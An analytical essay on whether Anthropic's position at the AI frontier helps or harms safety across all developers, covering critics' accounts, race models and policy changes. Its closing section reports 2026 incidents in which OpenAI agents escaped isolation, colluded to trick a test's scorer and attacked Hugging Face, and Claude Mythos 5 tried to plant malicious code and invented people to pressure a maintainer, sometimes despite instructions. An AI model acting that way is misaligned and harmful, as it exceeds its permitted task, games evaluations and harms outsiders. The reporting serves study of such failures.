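Anthropic's reasons for being at the frontier have changed as its position has. In 2023, *Core views* mainly gave the research reason and described the company as acting cautiously. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. *Core views* warned against accelerating dangerous technology, but it did not promise that Anthropic would never build or release the most capable model.

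Amodei's public remarks at the time were similar. In a 2022 podcast he said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build much larger models than other organisations, and that it should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. In 2023 he said Anthropic had not caused the big acceleration that began in late 2022, around the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more dangerous models to the safety measures it had ready. The policy did not limit how capable Anthropic's models could be relative to its rivals' models.

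Some people recall hearing something stronger in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came to believe that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 and described a more specific plan. Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to raise the public level before catching up. But an Anthropic employee remembered trying to understand the strategy before joining and never concluding that the company would refuse to advance the state of the art. The employee thought it would consider carefully when to release models and would advance capabilities for safety work.

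These recollections led to a public dispute in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than competing models. Critics said the company was misleading people either way, because either the announcement was wrong or Anthropic was pushing the frontier after leading people to expect that it would not. They also quoted a leaked investor pitch that predicted the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

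Defenders answered that Claude 3 hardly advanced the frontier. Apart from one difficult science test, it did not do much better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, and it did worse than a later version of GPT-4. They said Anthropic had talked about staying on the frontier, and that listeners had turned this into a promise to stay behind it. Gwern thought even the investor pitch could be consistent with the plan he remembered, since a company can build an overwhelming lead without releasing its best model. Several employees later said the company had never explicitly committed to holding back, though doing so might have been its practical priority for a time.

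The published record supports the defenders on the narrow question, since nobody has produced a written promise not to advance the frontier, but it does not settle what Amodei told people privately. He may have been unclear, they may have heard more than he said, or he may have changed his mind. The critics still have a good point, because investors, recruits and supporters were deciding whether to help Anthropic, and some of them believed that it would avoid leading. If Anthropic knew of this belief, it could easily have corrected it.

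By 2026 the public position was clear. In October Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier, and in November he wrote that they work better if that company is in the lead. Under the research argument, Anthropic only needed to keep up, but the influence argument gives it a reason to be first.

### What Anthropic says it has given up

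Amodei's October statement was a reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. A draft federal AI bill written by Anthropic had leaked to the press that month. Critics objected that it would override parts of state law and make it too hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that the company would revise the language on state law. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is understood to be asking for what is in it. Calvin felt that Anthropic had still not engaged with the central issue, and he listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company it was.

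Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out both Calvin's list and the reply. Four of Calvin's items concern capability:

- an in-house team to design chips;
- deals for $500 billion worth of computing power;
- Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks;
- heavy internal spending of computing power on speeding up AI research.

Two concern Anthropic's rules for itself. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and a second, weaker framework puts no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. The last three concern its dealings with government: the draft bill, a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and the comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

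Amodei replied that the first four items were ordinary business and older than his call for a slower pace. He defended the changes to the company's rules as necessary flexibility, and he accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He then gave nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost the company commercially and made AI safer:

- its role in passing SB 53, California's AI safety law;
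- strict safeguards against biological weapons, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against it;
- the delayed release of Mythos;
- an essay calling for AI regulation;
- a dispute with the US Department of War;
- support for export controls;
- a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China;
- detailed public reports on its models and their risks;
- a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

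He believed these far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions had significant downsides and does not think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them, in ways the public could not always see.

The sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic will give things up for safety, which is a premise of both the bet on a careful developer and the plan to spend a lead. They do not show that its ratio has improved, because they are mostly safety efforts, and the ratio also depends on work that increases capability, such as the first four items on Calvin's list. Even if those items are ordinary business, they increase capability just as much. The race to the top also depends on how rivals responded, which most of Amodei's list does not cover. SB 53 is a partial exception because a law applies to rivals whether or not they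 want to follow Anthropic's example.

The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy does the most damage to the argument from a lead, in which people accept faster progress now in return for a pause later. The earlier policy had at least committed Anthropic to stopping under stated conditions. Now outsiders must rely on the judgement of Anthropic's managers at the moment when those managers would have the most to lose by stopping. Amodei's case for flexibility may still be sound, since if one company stops alone, a less careful one may take its place.

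## The case for judging by the ratio across all developers

If an AI developer loses control of a model, or someone uses the model to build a biological weapon, the victims could include people who never used it and the staff of every rival company. A careful developer can therefore avoid causing a disaster and still be harmed by one that another developer causes. People who judge by the frontier-wide ratio conclude that a company's good safety record matters only as far as it reduces the total danger.

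Suppose developer A has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, B and C have a 10% chance each, and the three risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 20.6%. If A halves its own risk, the total falls only to 19.8%. If A's progress also makes B and C hurry, and their risks rise from 10% to 10.5% each, the total is 20.7%, slightly higher than at the start. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small effect on less careful rivals can cancel a large improvement at a careful company.

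Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe partly through luck. If he is right, a lack of severe incidents may make a company's own ratio look better than it is.

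Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in the same week, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, understanding the danger better could make a company race harder.

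### Zarkesh's letter

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) applies the frontier-wide standard to Anthropic in more detail. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh quit about three months before publishing the letter, partly from doubt that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

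The letter describes three ways in which Anthropic has sped up the race:

- It has pushed the frontier forward itself.
- It has helped Chinese developers through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities.
- It has put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

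Distillation is a form of diffusion, and the pressure on OpenAI and Google is a competitive response. Pushing the frontier forward would not by itself lower the frontier-wide ratio if Anthropic's advances also improved safety enough. In the three-developer example, A's private gain raised that ratio from 0.267 to 0.281. The claim that Anthropic worsened the ratio therefore depends heavily on what its rivals did because of it, and Zarkesh does not estimate the size of those effects.

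Zarkesh is more worried about Anthropic's attitude to other developers. The company justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead. This gives it a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, because a kinder view of them would weaken its case for accelerating. Zarkesh thinks individual employees have a similar motive. People who took the job to do good find it painful to consider that their work may have done harm, and they can avoid the thought more easily if rivals seem worse. Zarkesh did not realize how strong this motivated reasoning was until after leaving.

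This distrust could lower the frontier-wide ratio in a way that the three-developer example leaves out. Even with outside evaluators, a shared limit on capability would require companies to trust one another in ambiguous cases. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's hawkish views of its competitors and of China have already hampered cooperation. If cooperation fails, that will seem to confirm that the other companies were untrustworthy.

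Zarkesh's main example of a chance to build trust is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses. These are among the most closely guarded information at a frontier company, and OpenAI disclosed them without any assurance that its competitors would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but accepts that OpenAI may favour the measure because it suits its competitive position, and that pretraining loss is only a very rough guide to danger. Zarkesh predicts in the letter that almost any shared measure will draw reasonable objections, and that even Anthropic may struggle to separate them from its commercial interests. In December, for example, Anthropic's chief science officer replied that perplexity covers only pretraining. The objection is sound, but a company that disliked the measure only for competitive reasons could have made it too.

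In the letter, Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its work with politicians and several recent sacrifices, such as bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. Zarkesh still finds the company's net effect on the world hard to justify. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's own ratio could accept most of the letter and still approve of the company.

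The letter is good evidence of how Anthropic looked to one well-placed employee, though people who leave a company have a reason to believe that leaving was right. Its argument does not show that Anthropic's distrust of its rivals is mistaken. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. They may have been right, but if Zarkesh is right about the incentive, Anthropic's low opinion of its rivals is weak evidence about them, and its managers should look for evidence from someone with less to gain.

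### Safeguards that only careful companies adopt

Even safety research could make the frontier more dangerous if only careful companies use the results. The argument about uneven adoption, which came up earlier as a possible cause of a shift in composition, has four premises:

- Companies with more capable models improve their capabilities faster.
- Companies with higher safety standards improve their capabilities more slowly.
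- Reckless companies are more likely than cautious ones to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong work on advocacy and policy, cautious companies will adopt more of the new safeguards than reckless ones will.

If these premises hold, the leading company will probably be most reckless when safety research is strong and governance is weak. If there were less pressure to add safeguards, cautious companies would do only moderately more checking than the others, and luck or a single breakthrough could still put a cautious company in front. If standards were enforced, every company would slow down when it failed a check, and fines would drive out those that tried to evade the rules.

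The premise that safety standards slow a company down matters most, because the premise about adoption largely depends on it. A reckless company would refuse a proven safeguard mainly because it took time or money. If the safeguard took almost none of either, the reckless company would have little reason to refuse it, and the careful company would lose little by using it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks this is often achievable. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he argued that a company can sometimes get very large safety benefits while giving up very little. He thinks one purpose of a careful frontier company is to develop safety measures that take little enough time and money for others to adopt.

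There are several reasons to expect a larger tax. Safety checks use computing power, and a model that fails one may need months of diagnosis and retraining. Investors may prefer companies that spend on capability instead, and a company that refuses contracts on safety grounds loses revenue. In 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the US government designated the company a supply chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products.

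The slowdown from safeguards would also have to be big enough to change who leads. If safeguards slowed a company by a tenth, it would be 2.4 months behind after two years, which is less than the three months by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed model in December 2026. For a delay of this size to become a lasting gap, being more capable would have to make a company improve much faster.

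Anthropic's position in late 2026 seems to count against the argument. The company best known for caution had the leading public model, so caution cannot have been a severe handicap. Critics can reply that Anthropic stayed ahead by giving up caution where it would have slowed the company down, for example by dropping its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. In that case, caution does slow a developer down, but Anthropic has avoided part of the slowdown. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have advanced under its older rules.

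If the argument holds, the value of safety research depends on who has to use it. The same research could lower the frontier-wide ratio when safeguards are voluntary and raise it when every developer must adopt them.

### Racing and changing the circumstances

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, and other critics signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The centre's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement as a challenge to the company's safety branding. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the centre led the effort and that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Hendrycks, the centre's executive director, is also one of the two researchers who proposed improving a safety-capabilities ratio.

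The signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be first with recursively self-improving AI, even though the company has warned that such AI could slip out of human control or put too much power in too few hands. The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political advantage.

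So someone can sign the statement and still think Anthropic takes more care than its rivals. The signatories' complaint about racing is that care at one company does not excuse joining a race the company itself calls dangerous. They do not estimate how much Anthropic has sped up the race. They probably disagree about much else, since they include Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence threatens everyone's life, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster technological progress. The list shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is weak evidence for any particular account of how the company affects the frontier.

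In an essay the next day, Soares says the leaders of AI companies excuse themselves by claiming that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He demands that they change the circumstances too. This demand is also a test of how a company uses its influence. A company with excellent safety methods would still fail if it used that influence mainly to protect its position. The test is hard to apply because Soares asks for "everything in your power" without specifying how much of its lead a company should give up for a slightly better chance of a law that binds everyone.

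In a September television interview that Soares also describes, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei brought up Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon was not primarily worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately. His criticism had covered the whole race, including Anthropic's part in it.

Another objection to the careful company's reasoning is the moral one that everyone can use it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the writer Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies and their employees should stop now and warn the public. Alexander argues in *Against SURA* (2026) that a global pause would be best, but he wants a backup plan in case nobody can arrange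 one. His backup is a joint version of the plan to use a lead for safety research, in which careful companies would pause together near the dangerous point and release their AI just before less careful rivals caught up.

Buterin summarises the reasoning behind this plan as being that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He finds this functionally the same as an American technology entrepreneur's much more aggressive, nationalist call for acceleration. He prefers a rule that Alexander himself used to defend, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way. If every developer that trusted itself more than its rivals sped up, all of them might speed up, though at most one could be right that it was the most trustworthy.

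The industry's history gives this objection some force, because in two cases worry about AI led to another competitor at the frontier. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recalls that warnings about AI alarmed Elon Musk in 2014 and that he then turned to building it himself. Anthropic's founders later distrusted OpenAI and started a company that now competes with it.

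### Whether rivals would have advanced anyway

Karnofsky doesn't think AI developers are in a situation where everyone would like to slow down but no one wants to go first, because too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them. He agrees that when people face a problem like littering, each should act as they would want everyone like them to act. But he thinks many AI developers would be pleased if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting ambitious staff. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect only a slight slowdown. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but thinks the absence of all those people would be bad on balance. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in this question, since his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's co-founder and president.

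Events since that interview have made his description of the rivals less certain. Goertzel reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei's September 2026 call for the frontier to slow down, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously. Endorsing an essay requires little sacrifice, and Goertzel's title makes clear that he doubts the slowdown was ever likely. OpenAI's disclosure of its perplexity losses is better evidence because the company gave up valuable information. The endorsements and the disclosure suggest that some rivals might accept a common rule, which Karnofsky himself considers necessary for a truly low level of risk, but they don't show that these companies would slow down if Anthropic did.

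If rivals would soon have made the same advance anyway, A is responsible only for making it happen sooner. In the diffusion example, B and C copied A's method, and the frontier-wide ratio fell from 0.267 to 0.256. Suppose that B would otherwise have found the method three months later, and that A and C would have copied it from B. A would still have built its review system, B and C would still have gone without one, and the ratio would have fallen to the same 0.256. A's decision would therefore have lowered the ratio for only three months. If nobody else would have found the method for three years, A's decision would have lowered the ratio for that whole time.

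The result also depends on what one imagines in A's place. The table compares the ratio of 0.256 with three alternatives.

| What would have happened instead | Frontier-wide ratio | A's effect |
|---|---|---|
| A exists but does not make the advance | 8/30 = 0.267 | −0.011 |
| A never exists and its staff work outside AI | 4/20 = 0.200 | +0.056 |
| A never exists and its staff join B, adding 10 units of capability but only 1 of safety | 5/30 = 0.167 | +0.089 |

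A critic could use the first row to show that A did harm, and a defender could use the other two to show that A did good, even if they agreed on what happened. All three rows leave out the possibility that B and C would have raced less if A had never existed.

Much of the debate about Anthropic concerns whether the world is better because the company exists. Amodei argues that it is, and Zarkesh came to doubt it. But Anthropic already exists, so when its managers decide whether to train or release a model, they should compare that decision with the alternatives still open to them. The company could have been good for the world overall while its latest advance made things worse.

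Nobody has a reliable way to estimate what would have happened without a particular company. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, tried to do it by judgement in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He weighed the useful things that a careful frontier company can do against Anthropic's added contribution to racing, faster progress and risky development. He felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about one with it, though he was less sure than he would like to be. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that the company has probably made some of its competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. A fair estimate would have to include that benefit as well as Zarkesh's three harms.

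### Whether one company can act on the standard

Another objection is that no single company controls the frontier-wide ratio. Suppose there are ten developers. Developer A has 4 units of safety and 10 of capability, and the others each have 2 of safety and 10 of capability, so the frontier-wide ratio is 0.220. If A adds one unit of safety, its own ratio rises from 0.400 to 0.500, but the frontier-wide ratio rises only to 0.230. If the other nine then become 5% more capable, the frontier-wide ratio falls back to 0.220. A's managers would see no improvement in that ratio after much useful work, and might reasonably conclude that nothing they did mattered. A less scrupulous company could use this as an excuse to do nothing.

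Much of this objection no longer applies if one judges a company by how much it changed the frontier-wide ratio instead of by the ratio's level. A still gets credit for its unit of safety, and is blamed for its rivals' extra capability only to the extent that A caused it. This standard does not generally require a careful company to quit. In the original example, if A simply left, the frontier-wide ratio would fall from 0.267 to 0.200. Alexander complains that people who want careful companies to stop alone have no plan for what happens if the race continues. That is an objection to one proposed remedy, and someone can reject the remedy and still judge companies by their effect on the whole frontier.

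A company can also take steps that barely change its own ratio, such as sharing safety methods, keeping capability methods from spreading, disclosing measurements as OpenAI did, or supporting a law that would reduce its lead. Karnofsky's experience with farm animal welfare suggests that action by individual companies can be worthwhile even when only a law would solve the whole problem. Campaigners funded by his former organisation, Open Philanthropy, persuaded companies one at a time to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, and he estimates that perhaps half or more kept their pledges. He found this much more achievable than passing new laws, though he accepts that the goal was to improve the situation rather than to make it good.

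Benton points out that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk liability under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. He also doubts that governments will have the will to limit capabilities while outsiders cannot see what is happening at the frontier. Benton, who recently joined METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, wants companies to publish more about their capability gains and to report incidents and near misses. These disclosures would also make the frontier-wide ratio easier to estimate.

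To show that Anthropic has made the ratio across all developers worse, its critics would need evidence that other developers acted differently because of Anthropic, such as internal records of OpenAI or Google moving staff or bringing forward a release after an Anthropic launch, or evidence that Chinese models would have been clearly weaker without Claude's outputs. They would then have to show that the extra capability outweighed any safety that rivals gained from Anthropic. Anthropic's defenders would need evidence that its rivals were already close to the same advances and had already committed the money to pursue them, or that Anthropic's influence had improved safety at other companies enough to offset the acceleration. Anthropic's competitors hold most of this evidence, so Anthropic could not settle the question even by publishing everything it knows.

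## Whether the risk comes from the winner or from every developer

The earlier 20.6% chance of catastrophe for three developers assumed that any of them could cause one, whether or not it was ahead. If only the winner of the race could cause a catastrophe, and all three were equally likely to win, the chance would be 7.3%. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) analyses a race under both assumptions. Only some of its conclusions about which developer to help hold under both.

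### Two ways to combine the dangers

Jensen and colleagues use s for a developer's odds of not causing a disaster. The probability that the developer doesn't cause one is s/(1 + s), so odds of 9 to 1 make s equal to 9 and the probability 0.9.

Under what one might call the every-developer rule, each developer can cause the disaster independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is the product of their separate chances of safety:

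s₁/(1 + s₁) × s₂/(1 + s₂) × … × sₙ/(1 + sₙ)

Under the winner-only rule, the losers are harmless. Nobody knows in advance who will win, so the chance of a safe outcome is an average of the developers' chances of safety, weighted by each one's chance of winning, q:

q₁ × s₁/(1 + s₁) + q₂ × s₂/(1 + s₂) + … + qₙ × sₙ/(1 + sₙ)

Suppose a careful developer has a 0.9 chance of safety, a careless one has 0.5, and each is equally likely to win. The table gives the chance of a safe outcome at the start and after three possible changes.

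| Situation | Every developer can cause the disaster | Only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| The careful developer's chance of winning rises to 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| The careless developer's chance of safety rises to 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| The careful developer's chance of winning rises to 0.8, and the careless one cuts corners, so that its chance of safety falls to 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

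Making the careless developer safer helps a great deal under both rules, but putting the careful developer ahead helps only if the winner alone is dangerous. In that case, the lead raises the chance of a safe outcome from 0.70 to 0.82, and almost no reaction from the rival would erase the whole gain. Even if the careless developer became certain to cause a disaster on winning, the chance would be 0.72. If every developer is dangerous, the lead itself doesn't change the chance of a safe outcome, and any reduction in safety by the rival in response lowers it.

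The every-developer rule also gives the most weight to the least safe developer. Raising the careful developer's chance of safety by 0.1 would raise the overall chance from 0.45 to 0.50, while the same improvement at the careless developer would raise it to 0.54. Under the winner-only rule, if each developer is equally likely to win, either improvement gives 0.75. The every-developer rule therefore supports checking each developer separately more than it supports using the ratio of totals.

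If every developer's risk counts, the number of developers matters too. When ten developers each have a 0.9 chance of being safe and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten avoid disaster is only 0.35. If all ten relied on the same safety method, and it either worked for everyone or failed for everyone, that chance would be 0.9. If only the winner's risk counts, the chance of avoiding disaster stays at 0.9 however many developers enter.

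### How the developers choose

The chances in the table are fixed by assumption, but in Jensen and colleagues' model they result from the developers' own decisions. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which corresponds to capability, and safety. If it uses Xp units for performance and Xs units for safety, it gets:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, and s is again the odds of not causing a disaster. B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents β and α measure how quickly results grow with computing power. If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the safety odds takes four times as much computing power.

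The exponent θ represents the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety odds that a given amount of safety work produces. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect safety. If θ is negative, safety rises with performance, which Jensen and colleagues suggest might happen where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. To go from an even chance to 0.8 against one rival, the careful developer would need four times the rival's performance. The table assumed it could do this without becoming less safe. With θ at 1 and no extra safety work, quadrupling its performance would cut its safety odds from 9 to 2.25 and its chance of safety from 0.9 to 0.69. Under the winner-only rule, the chance of a safe outcome would then be 0.65, lower than before it pulled ahead. The careful developer's lead helps only if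 its safety work keeps up with its performance.

If no disaster happens, the winner receives a prize worth 1. If a disaster happens, nobody receives the prize and every developer loses an amount d. Each developer also pays for its computing power. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the equilibria, meaning sets of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. They checked each result at many settings of the model instead of proving it mathematically.

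Under both risk rules, making computing power more expensive for two identical developers makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. This is because multiplying all of a developer's computing power by c multiplies its safety odds by c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, doubling the computing power raises the odds by 19% if θ is 0.5 and lowers them by 29% if θ is 2. A higher price therefore helps when capability work undermines safety faster than safety work can restore it. When the safety tax is low, a higher price does harm because it prevents safety work that the developers would have done.

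### Which developer to help

Someone who trusts one developer more than the others might offer that developer cheaper computing power. Jensen and colleagues note that cloud companies already have such arrangements with particular AI developers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI.

In the model, a large enough subsidy for one developer's computing power can make the outcome as safe as anyone wants. When the others can no longer compete, the subsidised developer stops worrying about performance and uses its cheap computing power for safety. This is a formal version of the argument that a company can use its lead to work on safety. Unless θ is quite low, however, a moderate subsidy makes the outcome more dangerous, and only a much larger one makes it safer.

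The result holds under both risk rules, provided that a disaster would harm the developers. Under the every-developer rule, the losers could still cause a disaster, but a developer in the model with no hope of the prize has good reason to be careful, because it gains nothing from performance and would still suffer from a disaster. Real companies do not behave like this, because they can make money from second or fifth place. Moonshot AI and Amazon, for example, kept building models although others were ahead.

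Jensen and colleagues add that the result is not strictly true if developers want advanced AI sooner for its own sake, because a developer with no competitors would still have a reason to hurry. Amodei went into AI hoping it would speed up medical research, so his company may have such a reason.

Choosing which developer to help is more complicated when the subsidy is moderate. In one of the paper's examples, one developer is twice as productive at performance as the other, and a subsidy halves the price for whichever developer gets it. Under the every-developer rule, when θ is low, helping the stronger developer is worse than helping the weaker one. Both would otherwise have spent a good deal on safety, but a wider gap pushes the weaker one to spend less on it. When θ is high enough, helping the stronger developer is better, because neither developer wants to spend much on safety and the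 subsidy relieves the stronger one of some competitive pressure. Under the winner-only rule, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case with a safety tax. At the highest values of θ in this example, giving no subsidy is safer than helping either developer.

Defenders of a careful leader want to help the developer that cares most about safety, which may not be the most productive one. Jensen and colleagues first define a safety-conscious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. In their example, the careful developer correctly believes that A is 10, while its rival thinks A is higher and so expects a little safety work to achieve more than it will. Under the winner-only rule, helping the careful developer is safer than giving its rival the same help if the rival is overconfident enough. A rival that thinks safety is trivially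 easy will do very little safety work even with cheap computing power, so helping it mostly makes a dangerous winner more likely.

This conclusion does not carry over to the every-developer rule, probably because the overconfident rival is just as able to cause a disaster after it has fallen behind. Under either rule, helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious does not reliably improve safety. Jensen and colleagues find that it often makes the outcome less safe.

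They explain how this can happen with another definition of caution, under which the careful developer is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. The less careful developer is more sensitive to competition. If the careful one receives help, its rival cuts safety to stay in the race, and the careful developer's extra safety work may not make up for the loss. If the less careful one receives help instead, it faces less pressure and can do more safety work, while the careful developer gives up little safety to keep up. In one of their examples, helping the less careful developer is safer at every value of θ under the every-developer rule, but only at moderately high values under the winner-only rule. In another, with different productivity, helping the careful developer is safer when θ is high.

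The usual case for backing a careful developer compares it with a reckless one. That comparison favors the careful developer too much if the real choice is between companies that differ moderately. The model cannot show how much Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ, and it leaves out some benefits that supporters of a careful leader expect, such as influence on other companies' practices or on the law. Its developers also value safety only because they would lose the prize and a further amount, d, in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues note that their warning would not apply to a developer that cared only about safety, though a developer with investors and customers is unlikely to care about nothing else.

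### Which harms follow which rule

Other models of the race differ on where the risk comes from. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one company ruins them all, whereas Fudenberg and Koh tie the danger to whichever firm is ahead. Neither assumption holds for AI in general, because different kinds of harm arise in different ways.

The risk of misuse from released models depends mostly on every developer. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon doesn't need the best model, only one that is capable enough and whose safeguards fail. The market leader's strong safeguards do little good if a competitor's model can give the same help without them. Multiplying together each developer's chance of avoiding misuse may overstate the danger, because models with similar safeguards often have the same weaknesses. A careless developer that is far behind adds little risk until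 its models become capable enough to do serious damage.

Loss of control during testing is a clearer case of a risk that any developer can create. Developers test what new models can do long before selling them, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. If a model can reach other people's computers during such a test, it can harm outsiders even if its developer is not in the lead and never releases it.

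The winner-only rule suits a danger that only the first developer to build sufficiently powerful AI can create. If one developer's AI were powerful enough to stop everyone else from catching up, the future would depend on how that developer used the AI and whether the developer could control it. CA23's account of Anthropic's strategy ends with a step of this kind, the "pivotal act". Amodei's fear of authoritarians having powerful AI is also about who gets it first.

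The risk comes from the winner alone only if the winner is able and willing to prevent others from building equally dangerous systems. If it just has the best model for three months, its rivals then reach the same level with their own safety methods, and each of them can cause a disaster. The risk then comes from every developer, and a careful winner has gained time but has not removed the danger from the others.

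### Two incidents in July 2026

Loss of control during testing was hypothetical until the summer of 2026. On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had set up a shared message board, where they worked together on ways to trick the program that scored the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring program worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group.

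OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible for the attack as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), in an identically titled summary of the investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

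Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, so the investigation is much better evidence of how the agents behaved than of why OpenAI failed to stop them.

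Later that month Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that assesses frontier models. The institute had set several models a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. It had deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports.

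In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases. The institute also accepted part of the blame, because some of its instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, and because it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

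Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation for UK AISI, without any connection to the real world, to test whether this belief explained the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real, but it still attacked in every sample. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. A mistaken belief that nobody could get hurt therefore explains only part of its conduct.

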